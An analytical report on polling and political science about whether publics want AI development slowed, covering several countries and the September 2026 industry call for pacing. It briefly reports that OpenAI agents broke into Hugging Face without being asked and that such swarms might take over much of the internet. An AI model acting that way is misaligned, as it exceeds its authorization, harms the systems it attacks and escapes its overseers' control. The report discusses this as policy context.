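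Neither the Melbourne study nor Pew's international survey included a question about whether AI was developing too fast, or whether governments should slow or pause it. Concern about AI is a poor substitute, because in Pew's American polls of 2026 the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly was 11 points higher than the share who were mainly concerned, and there is no reason to expect the same difference in Japan or Kenya. To know whether the American majority is unusual, researchers would need to ask random samples in many countries the same question about pace, then give them a forced choice that names a drawback of slowing down.

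Research on public opinion about AI is thinnest in poorer countries. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in existing studies.

### Britain

ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned YouGov to ask 2,344 UK adults about specific AI policies in an online survey on 16–17 January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence. Support was highest for a safety regime for AI development (87%) and lower for prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment (75%), AI that could recursively self-improve (63%) and AI smarter than humans (60%).

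Even the lowest of these is a clear majority, and the poll was not a reaction to the warnings of 2026, since it took place well over a year before Anthropic's essay on self-improvement. But ControlAI's summary describes a comparison between "the current unregulated approach" and government supervision "designed to prevent potential dangers", and few people would choose the first when it is put like that. In *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI*, Perrigo (2025) concluded from the results that the public wanted far stricter rules than its government did.

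A poll from a sponsor with different interests produced compatible results. The Center for Data Innovation belongs to the same organisation as ITIF, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (ITIF, 2024) reports the Center's 2024 survey of over 2,000 UK adults, run by the polling firm Public First. Yet only 21% thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea (Center for Data Innovation, 2024), and 40% had not known that leading laboratories were trying. A ban on new AI research was the only policy in the survey that more people called a bad idea than a good one. Together, the two polls suggest that many Britons would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI research continue.

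Elena Simperl, who directs the AI institute at King's College London, said that the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better. She was commenting on King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), for which the polling company Opinium did the fieldwork in April 2026. Greenberg's *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI* reports that six in ten respondents expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest. Horton's *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (2026) adds that there was strong support for tighter regulation and for retraining. Those answers are about AI's effects on work, and someone who gave them could be for or against a slowdown.

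Britons also agree less when a policy resembles a typical left-right dispute. YouGov found 47% in favour of a tax on AI and 20% against. Among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green, 55% to 58% were in favour, but Reform UK voters split 34% to 31%.

AI is also not the issue Britons most want their government to deal with. In June 2026, the issues people named most often were the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%), according to the national statistics office (ONS, 2026). But in the same release, 41% did not think AI could have any positive impact on their lives.

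### The European Union

A third or fewer of the people surveyed in Germany, France, Ireland, Sweden and Finland told the Melbourne team that existing AI safeguards were adequate. All five countries are covered by the EU's broad AI law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. But its first prohibitions did not apply until February 2025, just after the survey closed, so the answers can't show whether the law has reassured anyone.

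A 2024 survey by Eurobarometer, the EU's polling programme, found that 84% of Europeans thought AI in the workplace needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, while more than 60% viewed robots and AI at work positively. These results show support for managing a technology that people expect to use, but they don't show what people think of the race to build more powerful models.

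Europeans disagree about whom to trust to regulate AI. Across the nine EU member states in Pew's survey, a median of 54% trusted the EU to do it effectively. Germans and the Dutch trusted the EU most, and the French, Greeks, Italians and Poles trusted it least. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI. Supporters of right-wing populist parties trusted the EU less than other Europeans did, so stronger European rules could become a partisan issue even where worry about AI is not partisan.

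### How far to trust answers from China and India

Chinese respondents are among the most favourable to AI. In the Melbourne study, 69% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and the same share considered existing safeguards adequate. Two-thirds were at least moderately concerned about the risks, the lowest share among the 47 countries. The study surveyed people online, and Pew's 25-country survey, which used random samples, can't be used to check the result because it did not include China.

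Censorship could affect these answers in two ways. People may hide what they think, particularly when a question in effect asks whether the government is doing its job, so the figure for adequate safeguards is less trustworthy than the one for benefits and risks. People may also answer sincerely but have heard mostly the official view of AI. The survey would then measure their opinion correctly, but that opinion might change quickly if they heard more criticism.

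Researchers can test for the first problem with a list experiment. They show half the sample several harmless statements and the other half the same list plus one sensitive statement, then ask only how many each person agrees with. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.6, about half of the second group must agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has admitted it. The Melbourne team asked its questions directly, so its data can't be used to estimate how many Chinese respondents held something back.

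Censorship probably isn't the whole explanation, because Indians and Nigerians, who have competitive elections and a freer press, were even more satisfied with their safeguards (73% and 70%). All three samples came from online surveys, whose respondents in these countries tend to be more urban and better educated than the general population.

India shows how much the sample can matter. At least 27% of the Melbourne study's Indian respondents said they knew of a law or policy on AI in their country. When Pew interviewed Indians face to face a few months later, only 14% had heard or read a lot about AI. Yet 89% of Pew's Indian respondents trusted their country to regulate it effectively, the highest share Pew found. Online sampling alone therefore doesn't explain the satisfaction. But most people who expressed that trust knew little about AI, so they were probably judging their government in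 general more than its AI policy.

### What worried people can do from outside the United States and China

The companies that build the most advanced models are mainly in the United States and China, whose governments can require them by law to slow down. Governments in countries such as Italy and Australia lack that power, even if a majority of their citizens persuade them that AI should slow down. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American and could move work elsewhere.

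Some governments respond to this weakness by concentrating on using AI. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that promotes AI adoption, thinks Britain has little chance of competing with the United States and China in developing it. In Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*, he argues that Britain should aim to lead in adoption, which requires public trust. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to try to reassure worried voters.

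Market rules are the most developed alternative. The AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based, and few of them would want to give up so many customers. But the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. A laboratory in California that used an unreleased model to speed up its own research there could do much of that work outside the Act's reach. It could also delay or skip releasing its products in Europe, and then lost revenue would be the only pressure on it.

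A treaty could cover research as well, if the countries with the laboratories joined it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues for one (Browne 2026). He writes that Britain cannot solve the problem alone, and that every government should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence, since none gains from a technology that nobody can control. Public opinion is not an obvious obstacle. In the Melbourne study, at least 60% of people in every country, including China and the United States, supported international laws on AI. However, the question did not specify what such laws would forbid, and people elsewhere have limited trust in the United States and China, whose consent matters most. In Pew's survey, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the EU.

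The remaining route is through the supply chain, where a few small countries have outsized power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has already restricted its sales to China under American pressure. Dutch concern about AI's risks rose from 67% in 2022 to 85% in 2024 in the Melbourne data. But if the Dutch government used ASML to slow American laboratories, it would be confronting its main ally. South Korea, which makes much of the memory that AI chips need, had the lowest concern in Pew's survey. Most of the advanced chips are made in Taiwan, which neither Pew nor the Melbourne team surveyed.

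## How does a majority opinion become pressure on a government?

American policy tends to move in the same direction as public opinion, but majorities that want a new policy often wait years for it or never get it. Whether a majority succeeds depends a good deal on how much its members care, who is organised against them, and whether politicians expect to lose votes over the issue.

### How often policy follows opinion

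Page and Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) examined 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which Americans' views on a policy had shifted significantly. By about a year after the shift, the policy had moved the same way as opinion in 43% of cases, moved the opposite way in 22% and stayed the same in 33%. When policy changed, it moved the same way as opinion about two times in three, and more often when the shift in opinion was large. Some of this agreement could arise without public influence, for example if politicians persuaded the public to support something they already planned to do.

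Burstein (2003) reviewed 30 studies of opinion's effect on policy in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*. Opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the relationships tested, and the effect was stronger on salient issues. But researchers can study only the issues that pollsters have asked about, and pollsters prefer issues that are in the news. Opinion probably has less influence on the many decisions that nobody polls. AI is unusual because pollsters ask about it constantly even though few voters rank it highly as an issue, so Burstein's average may overstate opinion's effect on AI policy.

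*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) provides the best-known evidence that the public has little influence on policy. Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy, and recorded whether the government adopted the change within four years. After they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and organised interest groups, the preferences of middle-income people had almost no effect on whether a change was adopted.

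Critics replied that the statistics could not support such a strong conclusion. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Bashir (2015) showed with simulated data that the method could miss a large effect of middle-income opinion. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. This does not settle who has influence when the groups agree, because a government that listened only to the rich would then give middle-income Americans what they wanted by coincidence.

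Another result from Gilens and Page is less disputed and matters more for AI. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. Change is difficult because a bill must pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then get the president's signature. Gallup's finding that 80% of Americans would keep safety rules even if that meant developing AI more slowly is therefore weak evidence that a law will pass.

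State governments show a similar pattern. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated opinion in each state on 39 policies, including abortion, health care and education. States where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it, yet policy matched the majority's wishes only about half the time. Both can be true because a policy may need well over 50% support to be adopted. If states typically adopt a policy once 65% want it, more support makes adoption more likely, but a 60% majority still loses. Majorities got their way more often on salient issues and in states with more professional legislatures.

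### The thermostat model

Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 article, and with Stuart Soroka applied the idea to government spending in the United States, Britain and Canada in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is colder than its setting and turns it off when the room is warm enough. Similarly, the public demands more of a policy when it has less than it wants, and the demand falls once the government supplies it. The model is

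R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy people prefer, P is the actual level, and R is relative demand, the gap between them. In the model, officials respond to R, so policy becomes stricter when R is positive and looser when it is negative.

Few people could say exactly how strict they want AI rules to be, but they can say whether the government is doing too much or too little, which indicates the sign of R, the relative demand for regulation. In February and March 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI and only 8% said too much, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). "Too little" was the majority answer among Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%). Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% said "too little". R is therefore clearly positive,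 and demand for more regulation is not confined to people who dislike AI.

Suppose AI speeds up while the level of regulation (P) stays the same. If people decide that more powerful systems need stricter rules, the level they want (P*) rises, and the gap between the two (R) rises by the same amount. Under the model, the share of people who say there is "too little" regulation should keep growing until the government acts, and then fall.

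A government that acts may still fall behind public opinion. Suppose the level of strictness people want, P*, rises by *g* points a year, and each year the government closes a share *γ* of the gap, R, between P* and actual policy. The gap stops growing when the yearly rise equals the yearly correction, at R = *g*/*γ*. With *g* = 1 and *γ* = 0.25, it settles at 4 points. If faster AI progress raised *g* to 2, the gap would climb towards 8, covering about two-thirds of the distance in four years. By then the government would be tightening its rules much faster than before but would be further from what people wanted. If *g* kept rising, the gap would never settle.

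All this depends on people noticing what AI can do, and so far P* does not seem to have moved closely with AI's capabilities. Pew's measure of concern has been level since 2023, and Annenberg's "too little" share barely changed between its two 2026 surveys.

People also have to notice what the government does. If they judge policy by headlines, a weak law with an impressive name could reduce demand for regulation as much as a strict one. Soroka and Wlezien found that the public reacts less clearly to policy in federal systems, where several governments share responsibility. Responsibility for AI rules is shared in the United States, where states pass their own laws while the president tries to override them.

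### Why a small industry can outweigh a large public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups with a common interest often fail to pursue it. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and be worth $50 to each of 200 million adults. The public would gain $10 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each company could sensibly spend many millions fighting the rule, while few adults would give up a weekend for $50, especially since they would benefit from the rule whether or not they helped. The companies can also coordinate easily because there are only five of them.

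In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson used this reasoning to sort policies by who loses and who gains. When a few lose and many gain, the few have the stronger reason to organise, so Wilson expected such policies to pass only when a "policy entrepreneur" took up the public's cause and made the issue hard to ignore. The standard example is Ralph Nader, whose campaign for safer cars helped produce a federal law in 1966. Slowing AI mostly fits this category, since a few companies would bear much of the immediate cost and everyone would share any gain in safety.

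No politician clearly held that role for AI as the 2026 campaign began. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) quotes an analyst, Daponte-Smith, who thought it worth watching whether such a politician would become dominant in either party, as Donald Trump did on trade. The article's nearest example is Abigail Spanberger, who won the governorship of Virginia in 2025 after promising to make data centres "pay their fair share" for electricity. Her promise concerned household bills, and data centres could pay that share without slowing AI at all.

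Trump's executive order against state AI rules, a priority of the industry, may be a case of concentrated interests winning. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) points out that more than 70% of likely voters had wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. The House had narrowly passed a larger bill that included a moratorium on state regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The industry therefore succeeded when Trump could decide alone, after failing when senators had to vote publicly on the moratorium by itself. The order might also reflect Trump's own views on competition with China, in which case lobbying would explain less of it.

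Shareholders and patients hoping for new drugs would also lose from a slowdown, so the losses are less concentrated than they look. Meanwhile, some of AI's harms fall on small groups with a strong reason to organise, such as illustrators who lose their commissions or people who live next to a data centre. By Olson's argument, these groups should be more active than the much larger number of people who fear losing control of AI.

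### How much AI mattered to voters before the midterms

Between 1% and 35% of Americans treated AI as a leading issue in 2026, depending on how pollsters measured it. The lowest figures come from polls that made people choose one issue. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and the closest category to AI in its autumn 2026 results (*Most Important Problem*) was the advancement of computers and technology. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts picked one top priority for Congress from a list. The highest figures come from two October surveys that let people call any number of issues important, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

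| What people were asked | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, in their own words (Gallup, autumn) | 1% (all technology) | Government, 26% |
| Top priority for Congress, one choice (Navigator Research, May) | 1% | Corruption, 15% |
| "Extremely important" to their vote (Gallup, October, in EconoTimes) | 30% (data-centre construction) | Iran, 47% |
| Among the most important issues for their vote (AP-NORC, October, in EconoTimes) | 35% | Economy, 85% |

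AI trails the main issues on every measure, but the size of the gap depends on the question format. Respondents give up nothing by rating an issue as important, so 35% is far too high as an estimate of how many people would base their vote on AI. The 1% may be too low, because an issue can matter to many people and be the top priority of very few. Housing also got 1% in the Navigator survey, yet housing costs were among the ten problems that Americans most wanted the government to work on in AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December survey that let people list up to five. AI was not among those ten.

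Wlezien has also warned that the "most important problem" measure combines how much people care about an issue with how badly they think it is going. Someone who cares a lot about AI but thinks nothing has gone wrong yet would name something else, so the measure is slow to reflect fear of a future danger. The Argument, an online magazine, found that a quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct but did not rank AI as an important issue. Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues.

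AI was becoming more important to voters, though from this low base. In January, Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th of 39 issues, but its importance had grown more over the previous year than any other issue's. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose's polling put AI above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue. AI could still decide fewer votes than abortion, because voters know where the parties stand on abortion.

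The leading issues are also much harder to displace than they look in a ranking. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that in October, half of registered voters called the economy extremely important and half said the same of health care. Energy prices had risen by about a fifth in a year, and the country was at war with Iran. The economy was still the top issue on election day, when about four in ten voters named it in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

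### A worked example: from salience to votes

A small rise in salience can matter in a close race. Imagine, as an illustration, that one candidate promises to slow AI and the other opposes it. The change in the winning margin is then

2 × *s* × *d* × *u* × (*a* − *b*)

where *s* is the share of voters who vote on AI, *d* is the share of those who see a difference between the candidates, and *u* is the share who would otherwise have voted the other way. The last two terms, *a* and *b*, are the shares of *s* who are for and against slowing AI. The formula starts with a 2 because a voter who switches takes one vote from one candidate and gives one to the other.

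In a hypothetical electorate of 100,000, 10% of voters choose a candidate based on AI policy, and half of those 10,000 see a difference between the two candidates on it. Of these 5,000 voters, 4,000 want AI slowed and 1,000 do not. If 40% of each group would otherwise have voted the other way, the candidate who favors slowing AI gains 1,600 votes and loses 400. Because these votes switch between the two candidates, the net gain of 1,200 improves that candidate's margin by 2,400 votes, or 2.4 percentage points. If only 2% of the electorate voted based on AI policy, the margin would improve by about 0.5 points.

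None of these values is an estimate, but polls give some idea of *d*. In October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked adults which party they trusted more on 13 issues. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither, the highest "neither" of any issue. That leaves 45% who preferred one party, close to the 0.5 in the example. In July, Pew Research Center found that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. The favoured party also varied between polls. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a September New York Times/Siena poll that gave the Republicans a small lead on AI.

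The value of *u* may be much less than 0.4. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats said yes and only 8% of Republicans did. Many people who see a difference on AI therefore seem to be expressing party loyalty, which means they would have voted for their party's candidate anyway. With *u* = 0.1, the gain at *s* = 10% falls from 2.4 points to 0.6. A candidate can raise *d* by taking a clear position, but gains little unless the position appeals to the other party's supporters. The same survey suggests that appealing to them is easier on AI than on the other issues it covered, since AI had the smallest partisan gap of the eight policy areas.

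The formula also leaves out people who would otherwise have stayed at home, each of whom adds one vote to the margin instead of two. It also assumes that the opponent's position stays fixed. An opponent who anticipated the 2.4-point gain could adopt a similar position, which would reduce *d* and cancel much of the gain. Supporters of a slowdown would count this as a success, because both candidates would then have promised one.

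### Pressure from votes that have not been cast

Officials may act before the public demands it, if they expect that demand to come. V. O. Key argued in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) that politicians worry about latent opinion, the views people do not hold strongly now but could if something went wrong or an opponent stirred them up. Some evidence suggests that politicians do respond in anticipation. *Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, 1995) found that the House of Representatives followed changes in the public mood largely because sitting members adjusted their behaviour, whereas the Senate did so mainly when voters replaced its members.

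Douglas Arnold developed the idea in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). A member of Congress deciding how to vote imagines a future challenger blaming them for a bad result. The blame works if voters notice the harm and can connect it to something the government did, and that to the member's vote. Arnold called such an effect traceable.

Members of Congress are currently easier to blame for slowing AI than for leaving it alone. If Congress ordered a slowdown and a Chinese company then took the lead, opponents could run advertisements showing the date of the vote and the names of those who voted for it. If Congress does nothing and an AI system causes a disaster, voters will probably blame the company first, and there will be no vote to hold against any member. A recorded vote on a pause would change that, even if the bill had no chance of passing, because after an accident challengers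 could criticise members who had voted against it.

When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional aides in April, only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters in the midterms, while 93% named the cost of living. Democratic and Republican aides gave almost the same answers. Their judgement was reasonable given the polls, but it concerned only the election seven months away, and they could still have believed that AI would matter by 2028.

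### Why attention fades

Public attention may fade before a legislature can act. Anthony Downs described the usual pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) and called it the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that the problem can be solved quickly. Next they learn what they and others would have to give up to solve it. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place. In the last stage the problem gets little attention, though any agencies and laws created at the height of interest usually remain.

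Gun policy followed part of this cycle in 2022. In June, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote, the same share as for the economy. By October, that share had fallen 17 points, according to Gallup (2022). The thermostat model also fits, because Congress had passed a gun law in between, and people who got some of what they wanted would demand less. Either way, the law passed within about five weeks of the shooting, while attention was high. The senators who negotiated it could draw on proposals that had been circulating for years.

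Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and if it lacked drama. AI in 2026 fits the first two conditions fairly well but not the third, because new models and incidents keep appearing, and each could restart the cycle before the previous one ends. But people can also get used to alarming news when it is repeated. Downs expected concern about the environment to fade more slowly than most, partly because people could see and smell pollution and could blame it on a few large companies. AI's critics can also blame a few large companies, but the public can't see the research that speeds up AI.

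## Do warnings of self-improving AI change what people want?

Most people cannot see AI research speeding up, so they learn about it mainly through warnings. Experiments suggest that a warning makes people more afraid of the danger it describes, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that warnings change which policies people want, partly because large majorities already wanted strict ones. On a single day in September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, which provided a test outside the laboratory.

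### Experiments with warnings

In three online experiments with 10,800 people, news headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants still worried much more about the immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report the experiments in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to read headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They wanted to test the claim of some critics of AI safety campaigns, who suspect that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions.

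Because the assignment was random, the headlines must have caused the difference. But everyone in such an experiment reads the message, nobody rebuts it, and the researchers measure concern soon afterwards. In ordinary life, many people would miss the headline or hear a rebuttal the next day. Being more concerned about catastrophe is also different from wanting a slowdown.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a much smaller study, measured the effect of a longer argument on the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of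 them completed matching surveys before and after.

Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the middle person only had to move up one range. Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their answer, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

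The average estimate rose most, by 12 points, among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, and none of them lowered theirs. It rose by 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the group is too small to establish a pattern.

Most people know little about these arguments, so a well-publicised warning could have a large effect if the public reacted like the newcomers. But this audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When YouGov put the book's central claim to Americans in general a few months later, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to give a higher number.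 They did not survey the audience again, so the change may not have lasted.

Support for a policy had less room to grow, because 93% of the 89 people already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96% agreed. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. If warnings work the same way on the wider public, they may strengthen existing support for AI safety more than they win new supporters. That could still matter politically where concern is widespread but weak.

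Opposing messages can also change people's opinions, as the conservative poll on the threat of Chinese leadership showed, so a politician who wants to weaken a warning about AI has an effective reply.

### Does AI that builds AI worry people more than losing jobs?

Pollsters have rarely asked about self-improvement as such, but ControlAI did in a British survey. It found about as much support for prohibiting self-improving AI as for prohibiting AI smarter than humans, and clearly more for prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment. An escape is easy to picture, whereas understanding the danger of self-improvement requires following an argument about feedback. ControlAI did not ask respondents to compare any of these dangers with unemployment.

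American polls have asked about the related idea of human control. In AP-NORC's poll of late September 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whom they interviewed, had both worries. He put losing his job to self-driving trucks first, then brought up the robots in *The Terminator*.

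When asked to choose, people tend to fear humans misusing AI more than AI acting on its own. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll came shortly after a series of well-publicised warnings about rogue agents, which should have raised the share worried about the agents.

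Self-improving AI probably worries people less than job loss does, unless someone describes it as a loss of human control. Many people may also find self-improvement implausible. In the same YouGov survey that tested the book's claim, 43% thought AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% thought it was about the same and 17% thought it was better. People who think AI reasons worse than humans have little reason to expect it to take over the work of AI researchers.

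In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. If that share keeps rising, many voters will have a reason unrelated to self-improvement to want AI slowed.

### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

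The essay proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety research. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting model training, so in this report's terms he was calling for a slowdown, not a pause.

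Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed on social media that a slower pace was needed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026). By that Wednesday, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) described a growing rift.

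Politicians were also divided, mostly by party. On the Monday, President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. House Democrats met privately to discuss AI on the Tuesday, and Barack Obama urged the party's presidential hopefuls to develop a clear plan for AI. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) also notes exceptions. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in, and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, was due to speak at the same AI conference as Bernie Sanders.

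AI companies profit from speed, so their calls for caution may seem unusually credible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that these calls went against the companies' interests. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already winning the race that Amodei proposed to slow. Most Americans also distrust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none.

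People can distrust AI companies' warnings and still support government action. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a dangerous race, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Someone who believes the warning and someone who sees it as marketing could therefore support the same law, though they would disagree more about a slowdown that the companies arranged among themselves.

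### Opinion before and after the warnings

The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The first wave, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), came well before the warnings.

| AI in day-to-day life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
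| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Opinion of AI worsened well before Amodei's essay. Between the first two waves, the share answering "more harm" rose 11 points, while "more good" fell 4 and "no opinion" fell 7, so much of the change could have come from people making up their minds. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. The share who had used AI to research a topic also rose, from 37% to 51%, so greater familiarity did not make the public as a whole more favourable.

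After the warnings, the figure fell by only 2 points. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin of error on the change between the two polls is 3.3 × √2, or about 4.7 points. The measured change is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, but not with a large rise.

A real effect could still fall within that range. Suppose 40% of adults heard about the warnings and, among them, the share expecting more harm rose by 6 points. The national figure would then rise by only 2.4 points (0.4 × 6). Quinnipiac would have needed to interview more than 5,000 people in each wave to detect that reliably, but it interviewed 1,397 in March.

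The question may also be the wrong one for measuring the effect of these warnings, because a person could read that AI might escape human control within a year or two and still expect it to do more good than harm in daily life until then. Other surveys suggest that fear of AI itself did increase. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll taken on 18–21 September, about a week after the essay. This pattern fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which suggest that warnings of catastrophe raise concern about catastrophe without changing everyday worries.

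How many people report that fear depends heavily on the question. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared four days after Amodei's essay. Two days later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) cited a Politico poll as evidence that most Americans believed the AI leaders' warnings. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. In a YouGov poll in June, only 22% had agreed that superintelligence would kill everyone. The 22% and 73% can't be read as a trend, since a person can be concerned about a danger without thinking it certain.

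Views on the pace of AI show no clear jump either. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 59% told Fox News in January that AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 71% on 9–11 May. About three weeks later, 65% said so in response to a similar YouGov question, but this time about 12% gave no opinion. Excluding them raises the share to 74%, so the apparent fall probably came from the answer options. AP-NORC's 64% in late September is within this range. It is 5 points above the Fox figure, which had a similar answer format, but Fox polled registered voters and AP-NORC polled all adults.

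Quinnipiac's September poll gives a better idea of what people wanted done about the pace. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down, which is close to what Amodei had proposed. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News had found the same preference for slowing over stopping two weeks earlier.

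In total, 77% wanted to slow or stop AI development, more than the 64% who told AP-NORC at about the same time that AI was developing too quickly. Some people who find the pace about right may prefer a slower one when a pollster offers it as a precaution. The share who wanted to stop is also larger than the 21% who chose a ban over guardrails in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. That isn't good evidence of a shift, because Quinnipiac's condition, that safety be evaluated, is easier to meet than the Institute's, that researchers prove it, and Quinnipiac didn't offer guardrails as the alternative.

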